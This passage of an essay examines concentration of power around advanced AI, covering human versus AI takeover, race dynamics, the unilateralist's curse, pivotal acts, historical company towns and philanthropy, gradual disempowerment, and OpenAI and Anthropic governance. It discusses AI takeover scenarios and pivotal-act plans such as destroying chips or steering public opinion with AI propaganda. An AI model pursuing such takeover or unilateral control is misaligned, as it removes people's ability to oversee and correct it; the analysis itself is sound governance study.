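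In the online discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that Davidson is right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. He expected developers to train AI more by rewarding results, which he thought would make alignment harder. Other readers said that an AI is much more likely to cause human extinction, because most people want others around, even if only to be admired or feared by them, and that humans who survive might eventually escape a tyrant. One reader doubted that wanting others around would restrain someone like Hitler, who needed people's cooperation and might have killed far more if he could have replaced them with machines.

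Hubinger's reply seems the most important, because Davidson's comparison depends on how well training shapes an AI's values. Someone who thinks training will fail could still make a strong case for human control. If a human takeover would lose a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover would lose all of it, a guaranteed human takeover would be better than any gamble with more than a 10 per cent chance of AI takeover.

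But nobody can be sure that a human takeover would leave a human in control. A person who used AI to seize a country could later lose it to the AI, like the president who wrongly trusted his robot army. He also couldn't ask many people to supervise the AI, since most of them would oppose his plan.

### What racing does to safety

A team that wants to finish first may be tempted to skip precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this temptation. Each of *n* teams has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a more able team can choose a higher level of safety and still win. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

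A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and each of those wins is now *ε* more likely to end in disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. The table shows the chance of disaster when *µ* is 1.

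| Teams | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

A team has high enmity if it believes its rivals would be terrible rulers. The more firmly teams believe this, the more risk they take to win, so the fear that justifies entering the race also makes it more dangerous. If a careful group joins two fully hostile teams and behaves as they do, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent. To bring it back to 50 per cent, the group would have to reduce everyone's enmity to about 0.67. The group could refuse to cut corners, but then it would win only if it were capable enough to make up for its caution.

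Knowing more can also make the teams less safe. With two fully hostile teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each team knows its own ability, and is also 67 per cent if both teams know each other's. A team that knows it is behind has more reason to take risks, and a leading team that knows a rival is close has less room for caution.

More teams can make a disaster less likely if ability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own ability. Only weak teams then cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. The model leaves out laws and the possibility that a careful newcomer invents safety methods that its rivals copy. Such methods could make entering the race worthwhile, but the newcomer would need to share them even when secrecy would help it win. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust,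 sharing discoveries and merging teams, which are difficult for a group that sees its rivals as villains.

### Five groups that mean well

Suppose five rival groups, all careful and unselfish, could each use AI to shut down every other project. Each will do so only if it thinks this would help humanity, but the shutdown would in fact cause a catastrophe. The groups judge honestly and independently, and each has a 16 per cent chance of mistakenly deciding to go ahead. The chance that all five hold back is 0.84^5, or about 42 per cent, so the chance that at least one acts is about 58 per cent. With ten groups it would be 83 per cent.

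Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. The group that acts is the one that made the largest mistake in favour of acting, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item is worth. This can happen even if none of the groups is selfish or biased.

The groups' mistakes might not be independent, because AI researchers read the same papers, move between employers and consult similar AI systems. The next table shows how this affects the result, assuming errors follow a bell curve and each group still has a 16 per cent chance of error.

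| How the groups' errors are related | At least one group acts | A majority votes to act |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 58% | 3% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 41% | 11% |
| Identical | 16% | 16% |

Shared errors weaken the curse, because five groups that think alike make fewer separate mistakes, but they also make a vote less useful. A shared bias is worse. If every group overrated its own competence, and this raised each one's chance of error to 30 per cent, there would be an 83 per cent chance that at least one of five independent groups would act.

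Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. They could follow existing laws, hold a vote or require stronger evidence before acting. In one of their examples, a group that knows three others could act should go ahead only if its estimate of the action's value is at least one standard deviation above the point at which acting seems worthwhile. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* likewise argues that people who understand the unilateralist's curse and adjust for it can avoid it. A group that thinks only it can save the world has probably not made this adjustment.

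The curse also gives a reason to let one group decide for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues note that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove it. In the example, this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 58 to 16 per cent. But that rule doesn't select the person most eager to act. If control goes to whichever group first feels confident enough to take it, the curse has already affected who gets to decide.

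People who act alone have sometimes done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access to them would probably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that, historically, people who acted alone have mostly done good. Bostrom and colleagues accept that this may be true, though they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest counting the views of outsiders, since many Americans might have voted for Ellsberg's leak. The government and the public could still respond to the leak as they chose, but a group that takes decisive control of AI removes that possibility.

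Requiring unanimous agreement would create the opposite problem. If any one of five groups could block a good treaty, and each had a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the treaty would fail 58 per cent of the time. A majority vote avoids both problems, but an agreement among powerful groups can also hurt everyone else. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) observes that society may be better off if mafia bosses find it hard to cooperate. Five AI companies that agreed to vote among themselves might avoid a catastrophe and still rule everyone else together.

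### Acting once and handing power back

Advocates of a pivotal act can say that the team would not need to rule for long, because it would use its power once, to stop dangerous projects, and then leave people alone. A commenter on *Pivotal Act Intentions* asked what the team would do after destroying the world's AI chips, since governments would treat it as an enemy and rebuild the factories. The team would then have to defeat their armies or become a government itself. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, agreed that the act would also have to prevent new chips from being made. He mentioned AI propaganda as a method that might not anger governments, though he did not claim it was a good plan. But a team that had to keep shaping what the public believed would not have given up its power.

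Critch argues that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone carries it out. A company with such a plan has to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other institutions stop trusting it, and as it grows, its employees begin to suspect one another of disloyalty. Rivals who learn of the plan fear an attack and speed up. If the company builds something powerful, its staff will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them.

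Critch agrees that humanity may need ways to shut down runaway AI, but he doesn't think AI companies should develop or use them. A company could instead show influential outsiders what its systems can do and help them write regulations. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he argues that many people and institutions could make the world safe together.

Wentworth replied that governments had not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, despite frightening demonstrations. He thought one team acting alone was many times more likely to succeed than the world's governments acting together, even after allowing for the harm Critch described. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also doubted that governments would cooperate, told Critch to get the virus research banned first. About a year later, Wentworth conceded that governments had moved slightly closer to restricting AI than he had expected.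 His doubts about governments are reasonable, but he was comparing ways to prevent extinction and did not count the harm that a successful team might do if it stayed in power.

A promise to hand power back is believable if it would be hard for the person who made it to break. Other people would have to control something he needed, such as the supply of chips or part of the authority to command his AI systems. They would also have to decide when the danger was over. If he decides that himself, he can postpone the handover forever and still be sincere. In October 1793 the French revolutionary assembly, in which Robespierre was a leading figure, suspended its new constitution until peace returned, and the constitution never took effect.

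George Washington is a more encouraging example, since he resigned his command in 1783 after winning the American War of Independence. But his soldiers were unpaid and could go home, and the thirteen states had their own governments. A ruler with an obedient AI army would face neither obstacle, so whether he kept his promise would depend much more on his character.

He would also have to decide who should receive the power. If he took control because his rivals were dangerous and wide access was worse, he could give the same reasons for keeping it. To make his promise to hand over power credible, he would need to say in advance what would have to change first, and let someone else check whether it had.

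### Whether attack or defence wins

The case against spreading power depends on what a few dangerous people could do with it. Nielsen describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits, some of whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse. By one historian's account, police found enough sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed only dozens, partly because its members lacked competence. Superhuman AI could supply it. A developer could train its AI to refuse requests for help with such attacks, but Nielsen thinks other people would build versions that did not refuse.

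Herd thinks defenders would have to stop every kind of attack, while an attacker would need only one to work. If there were 20 kinds of potentially catastrophic attack and defenders had an independent 95 per cent chance of stopping each, they would have only a 36 per cent chance of stopping all 20. With a 99 per cent chance of stopping each, this would rise to 82 per cent. Herd also expects whoever strikes first to have an advantage, which would favour the most vicious people. He limits this argument to AI that can invent weapons capable of catastrophic attacks or rapidly improve itself, and thinks sharing weaker models widely probably makes the world safer.

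Vladimir Slepnev, who debated Herd online in 2026 under the name cousin_it, argues that defence improves along with attack. If someone designed a virus in a basement, another person's AI could find a cure, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. Larger weapons would be easier to detect. Ordinary people could use their own AI to look after themselves and resist powerful people on a small scale. Slepnev also thinks history supports spreading power among the people it affects, since India's great famines ended after independence.

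Slepnev concedes that someone might invent a weapon that no defender could stop, but he considers the danger from powerful rulers much more certain. He is persuasive about the record of unaccountable rulers, but his examples of defence work only if the defenders have enough time. A cure that takes a week to design may take months to manufacture and distribute, and a virus could spread widely before then. Herd's case is also incomplete, because nobody knows whether the weapons he fears are possible or how many people would try to use them.

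Slepnev and Herd agree more than their debate suggests. Slepnev would prefer that nobody build such AI, or that it follow human morality instead of one person's orders, and Herd would prefer to slow down. Both fear a contest between a few rulers with obedient AI. Slepnev expects those who spend least on helping ordinary people to win, and Herd expects competition to make the rulers crueller.

People can also use a powerful AI without controlling it. A company can let millions of people ask its model for medical or legal advice while blocking requests for weapons, and a public body could set the rules instead of the company. This would give people many of the benefits Slepnev wants without giving each of them a system that could help them cause a catastrophe. But somebody would have to stop people from building unrestricted systems in secret. Herd thinks this would require very close surveillance,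 and that whoever had AI strong enough to enforce the rules could also use it to rule. If he is right, even an authority set up only to prevent catastrophic weapons could become the kind of ruler Slepnev fears.

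## Control of an economy by people with a moral mission

Owning a large company may be enough to give a person great power over others, even if he never seizes a government or builds superintelligence first. An owner who disapproves of drinking can refuse to hire drinkers, and if he also owns the town, he can stop anyone from opening a bar. He can decide who gets a house and which shops may trade there, and fund schools that teach what he thinks children should learn. He holds no public office, and people who dislike his rules can leave. How free they are depends on what they would lose by leaving, and on whether he would lose anything if they did.

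### George Pullman's town

In 1880 George Pullman, who made luxury railway carriages, began building a town for his workers on the prairie south of Chicago. By 1884 it had about 8,000 residents. Pullman explained his aims in testimony to a federal commission, printed in Pullman and Wickes's *The Strike at Pullman*. He expected good homes to attract the best mechanics, and he wanted to keep out "baneful influences" so that the workers and their children would improve. He also set rents to earn 6 per cent a year on the company's investment.

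The economist Richard Ely's *Pullman* (1885) described a town with wide paved streets, neat lawns and a library of 6,000 books donated by George Pullman. Even the cheapest flats had gas and running water. About seven residents in a thousand died each year, compared with fifteen in the rest of the district, and Ely put rents at roughly three-fifths of Chicago's. But wages were no higher than elsewhere. A five-room cottage cost $17 a month, about half the pay of an unskilled labourer on $1.30 a day, so the poorest workers crowded into small flats that visitors rarely saw.

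The company owned every building and would not sell any, because a buyer might let in influences Pullman wanted to exclude. It allowed only one bar, in the hotel, and tried to keep immoral plays out of the theatre. It could end any lease with ten days' notice without giving a reason. The town had no newspaper, and a Baptist minister who publicly defended an evicted family soon lost his congregation. Managers discouraged workers from setting up their own accident insurance. They also discouraged a woman who wanted to start a charity, because outsiders might think the town had paupers.

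Ely could not find one resident willing to criticise the town in print. The men believed company spies were watching them, so he took his wife's boots to one shoemaker after another to have buttons sewn on, and asked for opinions while he waited. He thought Pullman deserved high honour for what he had done, but called the town "benevolent, well wishing feudalism".

Pullman denied having so much control. He testified that only a third of his shop workers rented from the company in 1894, and that hundreds owned homes nearby. In *The Pullman Strike*, the United States Strike Commission answered that many tenants were afraid to move out, because workers believed the company favoured its tenants when work was short.

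In 1893 a depression led railways to cancel their orders, and by November the shops employed about 1,100 people, down from an average of nearly 4,500 the year before. Pullman bid for contracts below cost and brought the number back up to almost 3,300, but he cut wages by about a quarter without cutting rents or managers' salaries. The commission found that rents were by then 20 to 25 per cent higher than for similar homes in the area, ignoring the town's beauty and sanitation. Ely had found the opposite nine years earlier, perhaps because he counted both in the company's favour.

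Pullman said he had kept the shops open for his workers' sake. The company lost about $52,000 on the contracts it won, but it paid its shareholders about $2.9 million in the year to July 1894. The commission concluded that he had acted mainly for the company's benefit, to keep out competitors and continue collecting rents, though he may still have believed his own account.

The workers asked for their old wages back and went on strike on 11 May 1894. Pullman refused arbitration. He said that the contracts were losing money, and that he could not let a third party rule on something he knew to be true. He was probably right about the contracts, but the workers were asking who should bear the loss, which could not be determined from the accounts.

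Members of the American Railway Union across the country then refused to handle trains with Pullman carriages. According to the National Park Service's *The Strike of 1894*, the federal government obtained an injunction and sent troops, dozens of people died in the fighting, and the boycott collapsed in mid-July. The Illinois State Museum's *In a House Divided, 1850-1890* records that the company would not hire people until they left the union. The Strike Commission's *Report on the Chicago Strike* urged employers to recognise unions and explain any wage cuts, but the commission could not compel Pullman to do either.

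In *A Modern Lear* (1912), the Chicago social reformer Jane Addams compared Pullman to King Lear. She thought he sincerely wanted to give his workers the best surroundings at first, but came to care more about feeling benevolent and being praised by outsiders. He expected gratitude, and when the workers turned to a union, he saw only ingratitude. Addams was guessing at his motives, but she concluded that only the feeling of being in the right could have sustained him against public opinion.

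The strikers lost, and Pullman ran the town until he died in 1897. The attorney general of Illinois sued the company, and in 1898 the state's Supreme Court ruled that a company chartered to build railway carriages had no right to own a town. The judges were willing to assume that the company had meant well, but they still thought it was against public policy for one corporation to own every street, school and church. The company sold most of the town in 1907 and gave residents the first chance to buy.

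### Henry Ford's home inspections

In January 1914 Henry Ford announced that he would pay his workers five dollars for an eight-hour day, about twice the usual rate. He did this partly because so many people were quitting the assembly line that the company had replaced its workforce almost four times over in 1913. He also wanted to share his profits and to turn his workers, many of them recent immigrants, into sober and thrifty Americans. Roughly half of the five dollars was an ordinary wage, and the rest was a share of profits that workers received only if they lived as Ford thought they should.

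According to Loizedes and Sonnad's *Fordist Applied Research*, Ford set up a Sociological Department in 1913 to look after workers' welfare, then greatly enlarged it to run the new scheme. A married man had to live with his family and support them properly, and a single man had to show he was thrifty. Heavy drinking, gambling, a dirty house or too many lodgers could disqualify a worker. The Henry Ford museum's *Factory Facts from Ford* describes how investigators visited homes and checked bank deposits. Workers who failed went back to the basic wage, and Ford dismissed those who did not reform within about six months.

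Most workers qualified, and their families gained a great deal. The department offered them legal and financial advice and lessons in hygiene and English. By 1915 yearly turnover had fallen to about 16 per cent. One worker's wife wrote to Ford that five dollars a day was a blessing, but that the assembly line left her husband too exhausted to eat his supper.

Workers resented strangers asking about their marriages and savings. The company also pressured immigrants to give up their customs. Soon after announcing the new pay, it dismissed more than 800 Greek and Russian workers for staying home to celebrate Orthodox Christmas. At graduation ceremonies for the company's English school, students in their national dress climbed into a giant melting pot and came out in American suits.

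*The Five Dollar Day* (Meyer, 1981) links the end of Ford's paternalism to the First World War, labour militancy and political repression. Prices roughly doubled between 1914 and 1920, so five dollars no longer gave workers much reason to put up with inspections. Samuel Marquis, the clergyman who ran the department, resigned in 1921, when the company was cutting costs during a slump. A year later Henry Ford wrote that paternalism had no place in industry.

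Ford kept his power over people at work for much longer. Minority shareholders challenged him in 1916, when he held back dividends to expand the company and sell cheaper cars. In 1919 a court made the company pay its shareholders more than $19 million, but most of the money went to Ford, who owned over half the shares, and he then bought the other shareholders out. By 1935 his workers no longer had his help at home, and they had little protection from him in the factory. During the 1930s his security staff spied on union organisers and beat some of them. Ford did not recognise a union until 1941, after a strike and with a federal law on the workers' side.

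### Giving the money away

The steelmaker Andrew Carnegie thought the rich should improve society mainly by giving their fortunes away. In an 1889 essay, later known as "The Gospel of Wealth", he argued that a rich man should live modestly and manage his surplus for the community, doing for poor people "better than they would or could do for themselves". He opposed handing out the same money in small sums, because he thought people would waste it.

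Three years later, the union's contract at Carnegie's Homestead steelworks, near Pittsburgh, expired. His partner Henry Clay Frick demanded lower pay rates, locked the workers out and sent 300 guards up the river on barges. About ten people died in the battle that followed. State troops took control, and the company reopened without the union. Carnegie had publicly defended unions in 1886, but he approved of the confrontation in advance and was in Scotland when it happened. He eventually gave away about $350 million and paid for more than 2,500 libraries, which benefited millions of readers. Some of the steelworkers might have preferred shorter hours or higher pay to a library, but they had lost their means of bargaining for them.

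The political scientist Rob Reich argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that large philanthropy is an unaccountable form of power. Unlike a government or a company, a foundation that backs a harmful school reform has no voters to remove it or customers to abandon it. American donors can also set a foundation's purpose permanently, and taxpayers subsidise their gifts. If a donor deducts a $1 million gift from income taxed at 37 per cent, he pays $630,000 after tax, and the Treasury gives up $370,000 without any say in how he uses it.

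Defenders of private giving answer that majorities neglect people too. Julius Rosenwald, who ran the retailer Sears, helped build about 5,000 schools for black children in the segregated American South. White officials there spent far less on black pupils than on white ones, and most black citizens could not vote them out. Rosenwald could fund schools without first persuading those officials' supporters. Reich himself thinks foundations can be worth having if they pay for slow or risky experiments that governments and companies avoid.

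This defence works best when there are many donors with different aims. A scientist turned down by one foundation can apply to another, and governments can take over whatever works. If a few owners of AI companies came to hold most of the world's wealth, scientists and charities would have few other places to apply, even if those owners had pledged to give nearly all of it away.

### When owners no longer need workers

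Pullman's workers could shut down his factory, and Ford's could leave for other jobs. Those who could vote could also elect people willing to restrain both men. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could weaken these checks even if nobody planned it.

People influence companies and governments deliberately by voting, striking and boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues think people have at least as much influence simply because others depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Many governments built schools partly because they needed skilled workers, and the authors believe this helped South Korea and Taiwan to become democracies two generations later. They expect AI to reverse the process roughly as follows:

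1. AI does more of the work, so less of the economy's income goes to workers.
2. People have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what they want.
3. Strikes lose their force because AI can do the strikers' jobs.
4. Governments raise more of their revenue from AI profits, so they lose less by neglecting their citizens.
5. AI companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which speeds up the earlier steps.

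A kind owner might refuse to replace his workers with AI, but Kulveit and colleagues expect less scrupulous competitors to drive him out of business. Pullman cut wages when rivals underbid him, while Ford could double them because his cars were so profitable. An owner with no serious competitors could afford to be generous for much longer, but his workers and customers would have nowhere else to go.

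*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes how this might happen inside a company. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's work faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee costs. The company first stops hiring graduates. It then lays off junior staff, perhaps during a recession, and later their managers, until only the executives remain. Drago and Laine acknowledge that regulation, unions and cautious managers could slow this process.

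If a company pays a junior employee $50,000 a year for work that AI can do for $10,000, at least $40,000 of that pay is a gift from the owner. The employee would gain nothing by threatening to quit, because the company would save money if he left.

Drago and Laine named the "intelligence curse" after the resource curse, the tendency of governments funded by oil or minerals to neglect their people. Kulveit and colleagues add that such governments can use the money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A government funded by AI profits could do the same, and could also use AI as its police.

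### How much bargaining power people might keep

Many economists doubt that people will run out of useful work. As long as computing power is scarce, its owners will use it where it earns most and leave other jobs to people, even if AI could do those jobs better. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which also explains why a surgeon who types quickly still hires a typist. But the principle guarantees only that people will have work, which could pay very little. Drago and Laine cite Matthew Barnett's argument that AI could push wages below what people need to live on because, unlike AI workers, people need food and space.

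Wages might hold up if there were still some tasks AI couldn't do. Drago and Laine cite a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages collapse as AI takes over every task. If AI takes over many tasks and then stops, wages fall sharply but later recover. Customers might also keep preferring human nurses, teachers and musicians. That would help most if ordinary people could still afford to hire one another. Otherwise these workers would depend on the tastes of the few people who owned the AI.

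*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment also tend to assume that AI will keep improving without interruption. A long pause would give workers time to retrain and governments time to change their tax systems.

Evidence from the economy so far is ambiguous. Labour's share of output in American non-farm business was just under 54 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to figures the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published in January 2026. But the share had been falling since about 2000, long before companies used AI widely, and economists also blame foreign competition, weaker unions and the market power of large companies. On a broader measure that Kulveit and colleagues use, labour's share stayed near 60 per cent for over a century.

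Workers can earn more even as their share of income falls. If an economy grew from 100 to 200 while labour's share dropped from 60 to 40 per cent, workers' total pay would rise from 60 to 80. But the owners' income would rise from 40 to 120, so they could outspend everyone else on lobbying and newspapers. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and warn that prosperity could hide it.

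Governments also depend heavily on ordinary people for revenue. In 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes provided more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and corporate income tax provided about a tenth. Scholars also disagree about the resource curse, the idea that countries become more authoritarian as they rely more on oil and minerals. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for this to happen.

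Pensioners are perhaps the best evidence that people can keep some influence after they stop working. They do little paid work and cannot go on strike, yet governments in rich democracies spend a great deal on them, largely because they vote. Working people also support pensions because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. If nearly everyone lived like a pensioner, people would still have votes, but few workers would be left to support them. Their incomes would depend on whether elected governments could still tax the owners of AI.

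### A gift or a right

Two people might each receive $60,000 a year from the profits of AI, one because an owner is generous and the other because the law gives every citizen a share. They can buy the same things, but the person living on a gift has a reason to avoid annoying the owner, as Pullman's tenants did when he could evict them at ten days' notice. She is subject to domination even if the owner never thinks of stopping the money. He could also attach conditions later, as Ford did from the start, and believe they were for her own good.

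In some oil states, citizens live well but depend on their ruler's generosity. Most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live fairly comfortably, with help from government jobs and subsidies, but they have little say over how their rulers spend the oil money. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens of these two countries and Venezuela live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in new benefits. He was apparently more generous when he had reason to fear his subjects, and a ruler with a loyal AI police force would have less reason to fear them.

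Legal rights vary in strength. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by half, to about $1,000, and the next year the state's Supreme Court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. But the state constitution protects the fund's capital, and Alaskans who objected to the cut could vote against the politicians responsible.

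Giving people shares would make them less dependent on politicians, but they might sell the shares. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many poor people sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small number of businessmen ended up owning much of the country's industry.

An owner's generosity has some advantages over legislation. He can start paying people tomorrow, while a legislature may argue for years. He can also help people whom no law is likely to cover. If most AI profits go to American companies, Congress might give every American a share and send nothing to Nigeria, but an owner could give Nigerians as much as he liked. He could also put company shares in a trust that they controlled, so that they would not have to rely on his staying generous.

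*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes taxing the use of AI, and argues that governments should pass such a tax before they lose the incentive to do so. Workers can still strike, and governments still need the tax they pay, so people may be better able to demand a share now than later. But they would need to enforce that share after AI had taken most of their jobs, and a legal right to it would be worth little if courts could no longer make the owners pay.

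## What the leaders of AI companies profess and what binds them

Several people who could end up owning much of an AI economy say that nobody should have that much power. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sees two main ways for AI to go badly wrong: humanity might cede control to AI and be unable to recover it, or one person, company or country might become far too powerful. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ‘the world is right to be afraid’* reports that he agreed at a 2026 conference that people were right to fear powerful AI companies, then said the world "should trust that we are going to do the right thing".

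In June 2023, when an interviewer asked Sam Altman why people should trust him, he said they shouldn't, and that it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him. The board fired him five months later, but he was back within a week.

### OpenAI and the "AGI dictatorship"

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015. They feared that Google alone would control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work as well as people. By 2017 they needed more money than donors were likely to give, so they discussed starting a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be chief executive and own most of the shares. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly.

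Sutskever replied on 20 September 2017 for himself and Brockman. He wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Demis Hassabis of Google's DeepMind might create. He argued that it therefore made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk had said he did not want to control AGI, but the negotiations had convinced Sutskever that absolute control mattered a great deal to Musk. In the same email, Sutskever asked Altman why he was so keen to be chief executive, since his reasons kept changing. Musk answered that he had had enough, and he left the board early in 2018.

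These emails were private, so they are better evidence of sincerity than a speech. The founders worried about one person controlling AGI, though each worried mainly about someone else having that control. Sutskever objected to what Musk would be able to do under the proposed rules, without addressing who was good.

OpenAI's non-profit board kept control when the company added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* summarises a New Yorker investigation of the dismissal. Sutskever, then a director, had collected seventy pages of internal messages to show why Altman and Brockman should not be running the company. When the board pressed Altman to admit a pattern of deception, people on the call heard him say "I can't change my personality", though Altman does not remember saying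 it.

OpenAI's directors had no duty to make money for shareholders, and on paper their decision to fire Altman was final. But nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its main investor. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* notes that many of them held valuable shares. Microsoft and other investors also pressed for Altman's return. He came back after five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. A law firm that reviewed the affair concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

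This time the employees' power to refuse protected Altman from the board, the only body that could overrule him. The employees may have been right about him, since they knew him better than outsiders did, but they also stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried thinks the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted, because Altman stayed while the directors and researchers most concerned about safety left (Gioino 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

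In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director, and its safety committee can veto decisions about safety. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed to the change and can enforce its conditions. But nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to overrule themselves. Fried told Gioino that Altman had chosen the current board, and that such arrangements should be judged by how they would work under less agreeable successors.

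Musk had sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity he had paid for into a business that enriched them. OpenAI answered that Musk had been happy with a for-profit company when he expected to run it, and that he now owned a competitor. In private notes from 2017 that became public through the case, Brockman worried that it would have been a lie to tell Musk they were committed to the non-profit if they abandoned it three months later. Former directors testified that Altman had misled them. On 18 May 2026 a federal jury ruled against Musk.

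The jury had to decide only Musk's legal claims, but the evidence is also useful for the much broader question of whether Altman or Musk should control AGI. Brockman's notes show that he noticed a moral problem and described it clearly, and he later went ahead with a for-profit company anyway. His defenders can say that OpenAI would have failed without the money.

### Anthropic's founders and its trust

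Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had written most of OpenAI's charter. When CBS asked him in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman, he said no one had. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* quotes him as saying he is "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI. He has also said power is becoming concentrated "almost by accident".

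Some critics think this is a sales technique. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of frightening people to get regulations that suited it. Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judging that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it", based on long experience of corporate spin. The commentator Liron Shapira also believed Anthropic's staff were sincere, but thought this made matters worse, because if people who fear AI are willing to build it, everyone else will assume that building it is acceptable.

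In October 2026, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic published a filing that describes who can overrule its founders. The most unusual part is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank.

| Who | What they decide | Who can replace them |
|---|---|---|
| The trustees | Elect and remove four of the seven directors | The other trustees, under the trust's original design |
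| The seven founders, by majority | Cast 50.1% of the votes on the other three directors and on shareholder proposals | Nobody, unless a founder quits, dies, sells too many shares or loses the position for misconduct |
| Public shareholders | Share the remaining 49.9% of those votes | They can sell to anyone |
| The board | Hires and dismisses the chief executive | The trustees and the founders |

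The trust cannot itself dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. But it could elect four directors who would dismiss him, and the founders could not outvote them. This is a stronger limit on his power than most technology founders accept. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each of the seven founders has one vote, so Amodei also needs three of the others to agree with him before he can direct their joint vote.

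But the founders are not very independent of one another. Two are siblings, some have known each other for more than a decade, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that the group has stayed united since it left OpenAI. They probably share many blind spots. Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, chairs the board and sits on the committee that nominates directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* says she can sit on that committee only because the trust's power exempts Anthropic from a stock exchange rule requiring independent members.

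Nobody has tested whether the trustees would use their power against the founders' wishes. OpenAI's old board had more formal power than the trust has, but its attempt to remove Sam Altman failed within five days. A trust that tried to remove Amodei might face the same threat of mass resignation, from employees who also hold shares. Fried preferred Anthropic's design to OpenAI's, partly because a large majority of investors could abolish the trust, and he expected this to make the trustees cautious. He was describing the rules as they stood in June. The October filing sets no end date for the trust's power but allows for amendments.

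Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal status that protects directors who put the mission ahead of profit but does not require them to do so. Experts interviewed by the Associated Press thought the company had wide freedom to decide how to measure whether it was benefiting humanity, according to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Boston 25 News). The article also mentions that Google's 2004 prospectus included the phrase "Don't Be Evil", which was never legally binding.

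Each of Anthropic's founders has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. A Fortune headline put the total at $112 billion, far more than Carnegie gave away. But the filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders haven't decided who will receive the money or when. Giving it away would also barely affect their control. According to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, founders keep their say over the special vote as long as they hold 2 per cent of the shares they had when the company went public. The pledge is good evidence that the founders don't mainly want to be rich, but people who want power often care little about money.

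### Musk, Meta, Google and Palantir

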